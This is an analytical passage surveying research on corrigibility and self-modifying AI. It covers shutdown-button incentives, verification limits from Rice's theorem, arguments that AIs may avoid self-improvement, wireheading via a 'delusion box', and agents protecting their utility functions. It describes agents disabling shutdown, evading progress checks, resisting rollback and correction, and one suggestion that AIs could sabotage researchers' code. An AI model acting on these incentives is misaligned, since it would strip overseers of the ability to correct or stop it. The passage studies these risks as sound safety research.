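### What later proofs solve and assume

The failure of one formula doesn't show that every formula fails. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, designed a safety layer for agents that maximize utility, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In these universes, the agent has an incentive to protect key parts of the layer, which the indifferent agent did not have. Holtman acknowledged that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

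Other researchers have examined the assumptions behind the negative results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six behind one of Thornley's 2024 theorems:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers higher chances of better outcomes.
- It doesn't mind probability shifting between prospects that it ranks equally.
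- It plans by working backward from its last choice.
- It cares about tampering with the button only through the results.

Under these conditions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will tend to prevent its shutdown, though an agent that doesn't meet all of them might not.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, drops a different assumption, that the agent's preferences are complete. If an agent with complete preferences finds two options equally good, a slight improvement to one always makes the agent prefer it. People's preferences don't always work this way. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories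 (POST), which means they have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a short run and a long one.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points in a short run and 100 in a long one. By spending 1 point to disable its shutdown button, it can raise the chance of a long run from 50% to 90%. An agent that maximizes its expected score disables the button, because doing so raises that score from 55 to 90. A POST-agent compares only runs of the same length. Disabling the button lowers its score from 10 to 9 in a short run and from 100 to 99 in a long one, so the agent leaves the button alone, even if its score counts only paperclips.

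Incomplete preferences might be unstable in an agent that can modify itself. The agent could trade mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than it started with. To prevent this, it might complete its preferences, which would remove the protection. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by never accepting plain mint after giving up the chips. This works if training produces an agent that reliably keeps to its plans. Thornley reports that a method for training POST worked well in simple agents.

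Thornley sets aside the wider requirements of corrigibility, including what happens when an agent modifies itself or creates new agents. The inheritance problem seems to return in those cases. If leaving the stop function out of the machinery saves 1 point in both short and long runs, a POST-agent that cares only about the project also does better by leaving it out.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores that reward, in order of priority, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for lying or acting without approval. Nayebi also puts an upper limit on the chance of such failures over many rounds, even when the agent has learned the scores slightly wrong.

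The theorem's conditions seem very demanding. Let $\gamma$ be the weight of reward one round ahead compared with reward now, and $\alpha_4$ the smallest of the four safety weights. The theorem requires each safety margin to exceed a quantity that represents the influence of later rounds. The smallest margin is less than $\alpha_4$, and that quantity is more than $8\alpha_4\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The condition can therefore hold only if

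$$\frac{8\gamma}{1-\gamma} < 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}.$$

The agent must give very little weight to the next round. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With $\gamma = 0.1$, it is about 1.1 billion times larger for ten rounds than for one, so the learned scores would have to be almost perfect. People would also have to review everything the agent does, because it waits for approval before every action.

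The theorem assumes, by definition, that successors inherit the five scores. Nayebi proposes to hard-wire this inheritance, and accepts that an attacker could overwrite the scores. The assumption is reasonable if a protected core creates every successor, but an agent that can write and run its own programs can build one without using the core.

### Rice's theorem and checks that say no

Even if every successor inherited the check, the check might be unable to distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioral property. The theorem covers every property that depends on what a program computes rather than on its code, except properties that all programs have or all lack.

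Nayebi gives a similar proof for corrigibility. For any program $P$, one can build an agent that does something forbidden if $P$ finishes and otherwise does nothing. The agent is safe exactly when $P$ runs forever. A procedure that could always determine whether an agent is safe could therefore always determine whether a program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Nayebi extends the result to current proposals for using AIs to help people supervise other AIs.

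But a check can accept only the changes it verifies as harmless and reject the rest, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Suppose a proposed change searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and deletes the user's files if it finds one. The change is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture. The check can reject the change after a set time without settling the question. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a check, because the check is sometimes wrong, though only about harmless changes.

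A check that never approves an unsafe change must reject infinitely many safe ones. If it wrongly rejected only a finite number, people could in principle add a list of those exceptions to the check and so decide every case, which the theorem rules out. An agent can often rewrite a rejected change so that it passes. For instance, it could make a search stop at a million, so that the check could run the search and see that it deletes nothing.

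A check that required proof would be much more restrictive for large neural networks, because it would block nearly all retraining. Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to limit themselves to agents they can fully verify, and recommends statistical guarantees together with incentives, detection and response.

Another way around the theorem is to verify only a limited number of steps. Nayebi argues that such a check can be fast, although sampling may miss rare failures. A check of the first 1,000 steps would also miss misbehavior at step 1,001. But a time-out that reliably ended the run at step 1,000 would prevent that misbehavior, provided nothing the agent had built was still running.

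A check that rejects whatever it can't verify could also help with inheritance by rejecting any successor that lacks the same check. Finding an identical copy of the code is easy, but it is harder to prove that the successor will run it and obey the result. If the successor makes its own decisions by proof, the Löbian obstacle may hinder that proof.

### How long a check has to last

The skeptics' arguments are mostly about what happens eventually, while a developer may need protection for a limited time. Suppose a check has a 2% chance of failing permanently each month, which gives it about a 22% chance of failing within a year. With three such checks that fail independently, the chance that all three fail is about 1% within a year and about 98% within 20 years. Several weak checks can thus delay complete failure for a long time, even if none of them lasts.

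The assumption that checks fail independently is generous, because three checks that run in the same memory might all fail after one bad edit. The monthly risk could also rise as the agent improves, so a low failure rate in the first year is weak evidence of a low rate in the fifth.

Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that the first AI to pass human ability would have to get there without a single mistake that people couldn't undo. In that case, a check has to last longer, until the AI's goals are good enough that it no longer needs the check. He still recommended his improvement counter, though he expected a capable AI to remove it. A check that lasts a year is worth having if developers use the year to find and correct the agent's faults, but it is worth much less if they use it to build a more capable successor with the same faults.

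## The case that runaway self-change is unlikely without a check

A built-in check would matter less if runaway self-improvement were unlikely without one. Some people think a capable agent would choose not to improve itself, because its successor might not share its goals. Others doubt that each improvement would speed up the next one enough for progress to keep accelerating.

### Why an AI might not want a better successor

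People usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, used the standard case for fearing advanced AI to argue the opposite. People fear a very capable AI because its goals might conflict with theirs. An AI deciding whether to build a more capable AI has the same reason for fear. (Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how such an AI would act.)

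Giving the successor a copy of the AI's objective might not help. If an AI's objective counts only the paperclips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that objective would count only its own paperclips, and the two would compete for metal.

The AI could retrain itself instead, which creates no competitor. But training doesn't always produce the goal it rewards. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a setting with more chests than keys. They then put it in a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It had apparently learned to value both keys and open chests.

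An AI rewarded for making paperclips might come to value bending metal. Retraining it with the same reward could produce a version that values casting paperclips in molds, because casting is faster. The new version would make more paperclips, but the old version would consider the new one a failure. The old version couldn't easily copy its real goal into the new one, because that goal is spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to read.

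### The order in which three abilities appear

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on when it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk from a more capable AI with different goals, and aligning an improved AI, which means making it share the original's goals. These abilities could appear in six different orders.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger, as Salib first rates it |
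|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

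An AI has reason to hold back from changing itself only while it sees the risk that its successors will be misaligned and can't yet align them.

The different ratings for the fourth and fifth orders are hard to justify. In both, the AI gains the ability to improve itself last, when it already sees the risk and can align a successor, so it improves itself as soon as it can. Salib rated the fourth order as less dangerous because the AI would have to solve both problems without first improving itself, but this is also true of the fifth.

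Salib expected the third order, because AIs should gain easier abilities first. Most people can understand the risk from AI, few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People could use the pause to solve alignment before the AIs did.

He also argued that most conditions that would make the other orders likely would be good news. If aligning an AI were easier than improving one, people should manage it soon, since they can already improve AI. But this assumes that alignment is about as hard for people as it is for AIs. An AI with a simple goal written in readable code might easily check that its successor has the same goal, while people still struggle to specify what they want. Such an AI would have less reason to hold back from improving itself, even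 if its goal were dangerous to people.

### Gans's model of power

An earlier and more formal version of the argument came from an economist, Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, anyone can take everything that a weaker agent owns. People's strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1, and people of strength $s$ hold resources $f(s)$. A paperclip-making AI starts at strength 0 and can pay $c(y)$ to reach strength $y$, which leaves it with

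$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds - c(y)$$

If $f(s) > c'(s)$ at every level, each increase in strength brings in more than it uses up, so the AI does best by becoming the strongest agent and taking everything. Suppose people hold 100 units, spread evenly over the strength scale, and reaching strength $y$ uses up $20y^2$ units. At strength 0.5 the AI takes 50 units and uses 5, which leaves 45. At full strength it takes 100 and uses 20, which leaves 80.

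Gans then added two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and gaining power takes a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip AI now has a control problem of its own, which in his definition requires three things:

- The new AI's interests differ from those of the agent that switches it on.
- It wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker hold together.
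- It is stronger than that agent.

The power specialist meets all three. It would use everything it took to gain more power and nothing to make paperclips, so the paperclip AI never switches it on. The paperclip AI could still switch on a research specialist, because that specialist would refuse to create a power specialist for the same reason.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about specialists, because an agent that edits its own code, as EURISKO did, doesn't need to hand power to anyone else. Salib called Gans's assumptions contestable and tried to do without them, so he also considered an AI that retrains itself. Gans didn't claim to have removed the danger. He wrote in his VoxEU column on the model, *AI and the paperclip problem*, that the greater risk was a person who builds an AI with the goal of acquiring power.

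### Gambles and competition

An AI may see the risk and still decide to take it. A commenter in a LessWrong thread about Gans's column, also titled *AI and the paperclip problem*, pointed out that an AI that values every paperclip equally doesn't need to be confident that it can align its successor. If it can make a million paperclips itself and an aligned successor could make a trillion, it should build the successor whenever the chance of success is above one in a million. Unlike people who are unsure whether they have solved alignment, the AI can't wait for someone else with similar values to finish the work, because nobody else shares its goal.

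The same commenter thought that an AI could copy the code for its goal into a successor. Another replied that having such code doesn't mean having it in a separate, reusable part, which fits Salib's point about learned goals. But that difficulty only makes success less likely, and the gamble can be worthwhile even at very long odds. A limit on how much the AI wants would do more to discourage the gamble, because an AI that gets no credit beyond its first million paperclips has little reason to risk them for a trillion.

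Competition can make an AI more willing to risk building a successor that may not share its goals. Suppose an AI expects a 90% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a model that has other goals. If it builds nothing, its goals have a 10% chance of surviving. If a successor it built would have a 30% chance of both sharing those goals and escaping replacement, building one is the better choice for the AI.

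On competition, Salib suggested that AIs might agree to hold back more easily than people can, because they could show each other their code and there might be only a few of them at first. Self-improvement also takes time that a rival could spend on the task itself. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, suggested that an AI under competitive pressure might prefer only a little self-improvement.

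### Changes that seem safe, and changes that people make

Some improvements, such as running on faster processors or making copies of itself to work in parallel, seem unlikely to alter an AI's goals. Salib replied that better hardware might require a project as large as a chip factory, which people could notice and stop. He added that a mind running much faster might develop new goals, because it would face different opportunities. Copies could become rivals if each valued only its own work, and large groups often act in ways that none of their members intended.

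These replies show that such changes carry some risk, but not that an AI would find the risk too high. It could lower the risk by renting computers instead of building a factory, and by deleting each copy after a short task. Turchin expected AIs to prefer gradual changes for similar reasons. He counted around 30 places where an AI could improve, from its hardware to its learning methods, with diminishing returns at each. The gains could multiply, though. If each of the 30 improved performance by only 10%, the result would be $1.1^{30}$, or about 17 times the original performance, even if no improvement sped up the next.

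The more immediate objection is that developers may make the changes regardless of what the model prefers. Salib accepted that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human ability themselves. He suggested that AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. But an AI that secretly sabotaged its developers would already be outside their control, so the possibility of sabotage is a poor reason to do without a check.

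Salib's argument is about AIs that act on goals of their own. He set aside systems that have no model of their goals and that people use as tools to improve AI. Developers now rely heavily on AI to do research that they direct. Claude models write most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's automated research intern works on priorities that people set. An AI's reluctance to improve itself may therefore have little effect on how fast AI improves, though this doesn't refute Salib's argument.

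### Does AI progress feed on itself?

Even if nobody holds back, progress could slow because good ideas get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or computing power, which they called self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the added effort produces better algorithms.

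Let $g_A$ be the yearly growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises as a given level of ability takes less computing to train. Let $g_R$ be the growth rate of research effort. The condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\cdot \varepsilon_{R,C}\cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with Epoch AI's index and estimated that efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, so the first term is 1. $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5, meaning that a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. The condition therefore holds if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is above 1/6.5, which means each extra point increases research effort by more than about 15%.

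They had almost no direct evidence about that figure, so they made a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

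Cunningham and colleagues thought even 9% was probably too high. Staff were judging their own productivity, and faster engineering doesn't speed up research as much, because experiments also need computing power. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. With a twofold gain, it would be about 9%. So the calculation is better evidence that the feedback was too weak over the whole period than that it is too weak now.

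Cunningham and colleagues said the feedback appears to be strengthening. They judged that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This figure shows how much more OpenAI relies on AI, but not how much research that produces.

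### Spurts and bottlenecks

Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt". If a training run has two stages of 50 hours each and AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the run still takes 50.5 hours. Speeding up that stage further can save at most half an hour.

METR found something similar when it paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early, then made almost no further progress after the first few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one problem, but it fits the idea that agents quickly use up the easy discoveries.

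Testing may also slow the loop. Turchin reported that confirming a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. His example of 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses is still weak evidence, because a new program that was only as good as the old one would do at least that well about one time in six. He expected the testing for hidden faults to grow exponentially as an AI became more complex. An AI that skipped the tests would accumulate errors.

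A later estimate, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), leaves acceleration too close to call. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration therefore needs both to improve fast enough.

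Tadepalli calculated a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. A return above 1 means that doubling the total research done so far more than doubles what it produces. To allow for uncertainty, he drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, though he stressed that the 49% is not a probability. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth.

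The capability figure is based on the assumption that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. That percentage comes from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks and may be too optimistic. But the efficiency figure matters more, because the return on capability would have to fall by more than two thirds before it became the tighter limit.

The two estimates are compatible because feedback that is too weak today could become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI had helped research so far, while Tadepalli asked whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI took over more of the research.

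Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, and including it could change the result. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to. The paper also found that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though this finding is based on limited data and simplified models.

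All these estimates hold computing power fixed, but companies keep buying more. Cunningham and colleagues describe a wider loop in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. This loop could produce acceleration even if the research loop alone were too weak. Runaway self-change also doesn't require acceleration. If a system's capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the people reviewing such a system's changes could fall behind even if the doubling time never shortened.

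## Would an agent keep its own measure of success?

If people can't keep up with an agent's changes to itself, a lot depends on how the agent judges those changes. A deadline written into the objective works only while the agent keeps that objective. Salib's AI avoids building a better successor to preserve its present goal. If an agent uses the same utility function to score outcomes and to choose among changes to itself, its objective is also its measure of success. Would such an agent leave that function alone?

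### Omohundro's argument

The best-known argument that an agent would keep its own measure of success comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would protect its utility function from modification, whatever its design. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

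An agent picks the action that it expects to serve its current goal best, and it judges a change of goal by the same standard. After the change, it would work toward the new goal for the rest of its life and do less for the present one, so the change scores badly. *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript that Omohundro posted in 2009, gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. A less hostile change can also score badly. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist having checkers added to its utility function because it would then play less chess.

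The agent would protect the measure from careless changes, but it would protect a faulty measure just as firmly from people trying to correct it. The argument applies only to checks that are part of the goal. Like the LessWrong contributors who discussed failsafe rules, Omohundro expected a capable AI to work around any other barrier. Even if its designers gave it a revulsion to editing its source code, it might build another agent to run the edited version.

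The argument holds only if the agent foresees what a change of goal would lead to and judges the result by its present goal. An agent could be very good at planning and still fail to do one or the other.

### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens in each case. In their model, with every action the agent both does something in the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. It can make any such change at any time, so the model overstates what a real agent could do.

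Let $u_t$ be the utility function in force at step $t$, which gives a score between 0 and 1, and let $h_k$ be everything that has happened in the world through step $k$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next step compared with this one. At step $t$, the agent could value its future in any of these ways:

$$V^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

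$$V^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

$$V^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_t(h_k)\right]$$

The label on $\mathbb{E}$ indicates how the agent predicts its own later actions. With "present", the agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing them. With "actual", it uses the policy it will really have by then.

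A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step by its present utility function, but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change what it does. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but foresees this effect.

Suppose an agent can keep its current scoring function, which will give it 0.6 per step, or replace it with one that always returns 1. After the replacement, the agent would have no reason to do anything useful, and the old function would score the results at only 0.1 per step. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a constant score adds up to ten times its per-step value, counting from the first step after the choice.

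| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The ignorant agent sees no difference between keeping and deleting its old function, because it expects to go on working as before and scores that work by the old function. It could therefore delete the function for a trivial advantage. If doing so freed some memory, and the agent expected this to raise its score to 0.601, it would go ahead and end up with about 0.1. Everitt and colleagues describe this agent's main risk as self-damage.

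Their example of a hedonistic change is a chess program that plays through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and uses the bug to set its utility function to "return 1". They suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, and might be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to being shut down. They leave open which conditions lead to which result.

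### The theorem and its conditions

For realistic agents, the main theorem is reassuring. Let $\pi_1$ be the original policy and $\pi_t$ the one in force at step $t$, after any number of changes. Let $Q(h, a)$ be the realistic value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, scored by the original function $u_1$. For every history $h$ that the agent reaches just before step $t$,

$$Q(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q(h, \pi_1(h)).$$

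So by the original function, the later version acts as well as the original would have acted in its place. The agent may still modify itself, for instance to compute the same choices faster, but not in a way that makes its choices worse. The theorem needs several conditions:

- The original policy is optimal by the realistic value function.
- The agent knows what each modification will do to its later behavior.
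- The utility function scores only what happens in the world, so it neither rewards nor punishes modification as such.
- What the agent expects to observe depends on its actions in the world and not on how it has modified itself.

The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is still optimal, and the agent is considering handing over to a policy that would choose badly after some observation. It could instead take the same action in the world and hand over to the original policy. That option is no worse after any observation and is better after this one. Since the agent assigns every observation a nonzero probability, handing over to the original policy has the higher expected value, so an optimal policy never hands over to the worse one.

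Designers don't have to make the agent dislike self-modification, then, which helps because it might be hard to penalize harmful changes without also penalizing helpful ones. But Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may be too conservative. It will resist its designers if they gave it the wrong function and want to replace it. If they designed the function to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent may remove the learning, because the later functions are worse by the standard of its present one. It may also stop exploring if trying unfamiliar actions lowers its expected score. So an agent that keeps its function may still discard some of what its designers built in.

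### What a progress criterion should compare

A progress criterion that uses the agent's current function would keep the replacement shown in the table, because the score rises from 0.6 to 1. With a saved copy of the old function, the score would be 0.1, so the criterion would undo the change.

A hedonistic agent could be a problem for this better criterion too. After the switch, it still values the future by the function it will have later. A rollback would reduce its score from 1 to 0.6 a step, a loss of 4 points over its discounted future, so it has a reason to prevent the rollback. If someone had forced the constant function on a realistic agent, it would be indifferent to a rollback, because the constant function gives every outcome the same score.

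A realistic agent wouldn't make the switch voluntarily, but the function it protects may differ from the criterion's. Suppose a change would raise its score from 0.6 to 0.7 by its own function and lower it from 0.6 to 0.5 by the criterion's. By the agent's function, the change is worth 1 point over the discounted future, which the agent loses if the criterion undoes the change. If the agent would lose less than 1 point by disabling the criterion, it does better to disable it. An agent that preserves its goals therefore has a reason to evade the check where the two functions disagree, although goal preservation helps the check where they agree. Designers could try to make the functions identical, but then the check would share any mistake in the agent's objective.

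### False inputs to an unchanged function

An agent can also keep its utility function but falsify the function's inputs. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to report false wins.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between the world and the agent. It runs any program that the agent gives it, and the agent receives the program's output in place of the real observation. They asked which of four idealized learning agents would use it:

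- A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of what it observes. It would program the box to report a reward of 1 forever.
- A goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by its observations. It would have the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
- A prediction-seeking agent scores points for predicting its next observation. It would have the box produce something predictable.
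- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many possible worlds as they can. It already knows what its own program will output, so it has little to learn from the box and wouldn't use it consistently.

For the reinforcement learner, they calculated how confident the agent must be that the box exists. Call this probability $P$, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects in a world with the box if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ a step, since it brings a reward of 1 if it works. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if a world without the box would give perfect rewards. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

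$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings a reward of 0.6, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 71% sure that the box exists. With a reward of 0.9, it needs to be about 91% sure. Higher rewards for honest work delay the delusion, but an agent that keeps exploring could still become sure enough to use the box.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. It already gets perfect reward from the box and can lose it only if something alters the program that operates the box. An agent in this position would have a reason to resist a rollback or an update even though survival is not part of its utility function. They presented most of this as informal arguments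 about agents too powerful for any computer to run, so their work identifies the incentives but doesn't establish how soon a real system would act on them.

### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Omohundro had suggested a remedy in his talk, which was to define an agent's utility by what its designers actually want to happen in the world. A chess robot whose utility is the number in a register that counts its wins can simply increase the number, but under Omohundro's definition, changing the register would gain it nothing. However, an agent knows the world only through its observations, so it isn't obvious how anyone could define its utility that way.

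Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed doing it in two steps. The agent first uses its whole history of actions and observations, $h$, to find the most probable model of its environment, $q$. It then scores what the model implies about the world. If $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as where objects are, the utility is

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z).$$

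Suppose a cleaning robot puts a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera. It gets a perfect score if its utility is based on the camera image. If its utility is instead based on a model that takes its history into account, that history includes placing the photograph, so the model might give only a 10% chance that the floor is clean, for a score of 0.1. Cleaning the floor might raise that chance to 90%. Hibbard gives the example of caring whether his dogs are happy while they are out of sight in the kitchen. He judges this from what he believes about them, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would make his beliefs less accurate.

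Hibbard acknowledged a drawback of the proposal. Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what to look for in it, perhaps with text and pictures of the people or objects that matter. If nothing in the learned model matches the description, the agent fails or keeps searching. If the wrong thing matches, the agent could pursue the wrong goal without any tampering. Hibbard argued from two small examples and didn't claim a proof for a broad class of agents. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves.

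That reply works for errors that affect everything the agent does. It is less convincing when two models fit all the evidence so far and differ only about what counts as success. Cohen and colleagues encountered this problem with BoMAI, where "the reward the operator gives" and "the number in memory" made the same predictions until someone tampered with the memory.

Hibbard's design also includes a planned change of objective. The agent starts with a training function that motivates it to explore, and at some step $M$ it switches to the model-based one. A realistic agent in training would have a reason to block the switch, unless its training function counted only what happened before step $M$. A deadline in the objective could therefore help designers replace the objective as well as stop the agent.

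Everitt and Hutter's companion paper to the 2016 theorem describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn, so a higher reward isn't a success in itself. The agent could still gain by arranging for evidence that favors a function that is easy to satisfy, and they add a constraint on its actions to remove that incentive. The 2016 theorem is about an agent that edits its utility function, while the companion paper is about one that edits the evidence, so a designer who has solved only one of these problems can't assume that the measure is safe.

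### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the original policy is perfect. It would be natural to hope that a nearly perfect agent would do nearly as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this depends on what is imperfect about it. They considered four kinds of error, each with a limit $\varepsilon$ or a similar measure of its size:

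- The agent doesn't always choose the best action, but what it chooses is worth at most $\varepsilon$ less than the best, counting all later reward.
- Its utility function is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ a step.
- Its beliefs about what will happen next are slightly wrong.
- It is too impatient, so it gives later rewards less weight than it should.

An agent whose only flaw is an inaccurate utility function, inaccurate beliefs or the wrong discount factor can lose value, but self-modification doesn't make the worst case worse. It still chooses perfectly by its own utility function, beliefs and discount factor, so it never adopts a version of itself that is worse by those standards. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and a utility function that is wrong by up to $\varepsilon = 0.01$ a step, the agent can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$ out of a possible 10, and this limit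 is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

Imperfect choice is different, and the derivation is short. Let $\delta$ be the value that the agent can expect to lose from step $t$ onward because of how it has modified itself, measured from step $t$. Seen from step 1, that loss is $t-1$ steps away, so it counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent's initial choice can't cost more than $\varepsilon$ as seen from step 1. Hence

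$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{which gives}\quad \delta \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}.$$

The limit on the possible loss grows exponentially with $t$ until it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any agent could earn. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the possible loss is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches the maximum of 10.

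Tětek and colleagues also constructed an agent that does almost this badly. With the same numbers, it adopts a series of versions that work perfectly for 66 steps and earn nothing after that. Seen from step 1, losing everything from step 67 onward lowers the plan's value by just under 0.01, so the plan counts as nearly optimal. An agent that couldn't modify itself and stayed within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation would still choose well at step 67. The self-modifying agent doesn't, because it has replaced the procedure that would have done so.

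Someone who really cared 10% less about each successive step wouldn't mind. But designers often use a discount factor because planning far ahead is hard, not because they think later steps matter less. A higher discount factor only delays the problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit reaches the maximum possible loss after about 918 steps.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. An agent whose mistakes were random might rarely choose a version with a failure timed this way. Their model also leaves out human correction, which could matter a great deal. A test that ran each new version for 50 steps would find nothing wrong with the one that fails at step 67. A progress criterion that kept comparing results could undo the change afterwards, provided the failed version hadn't disabled it, and a time-out at step 60 would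 prevent the loss. So checks seem useful even for an agent with the right objective, because its own judgment may not preserve what it values.

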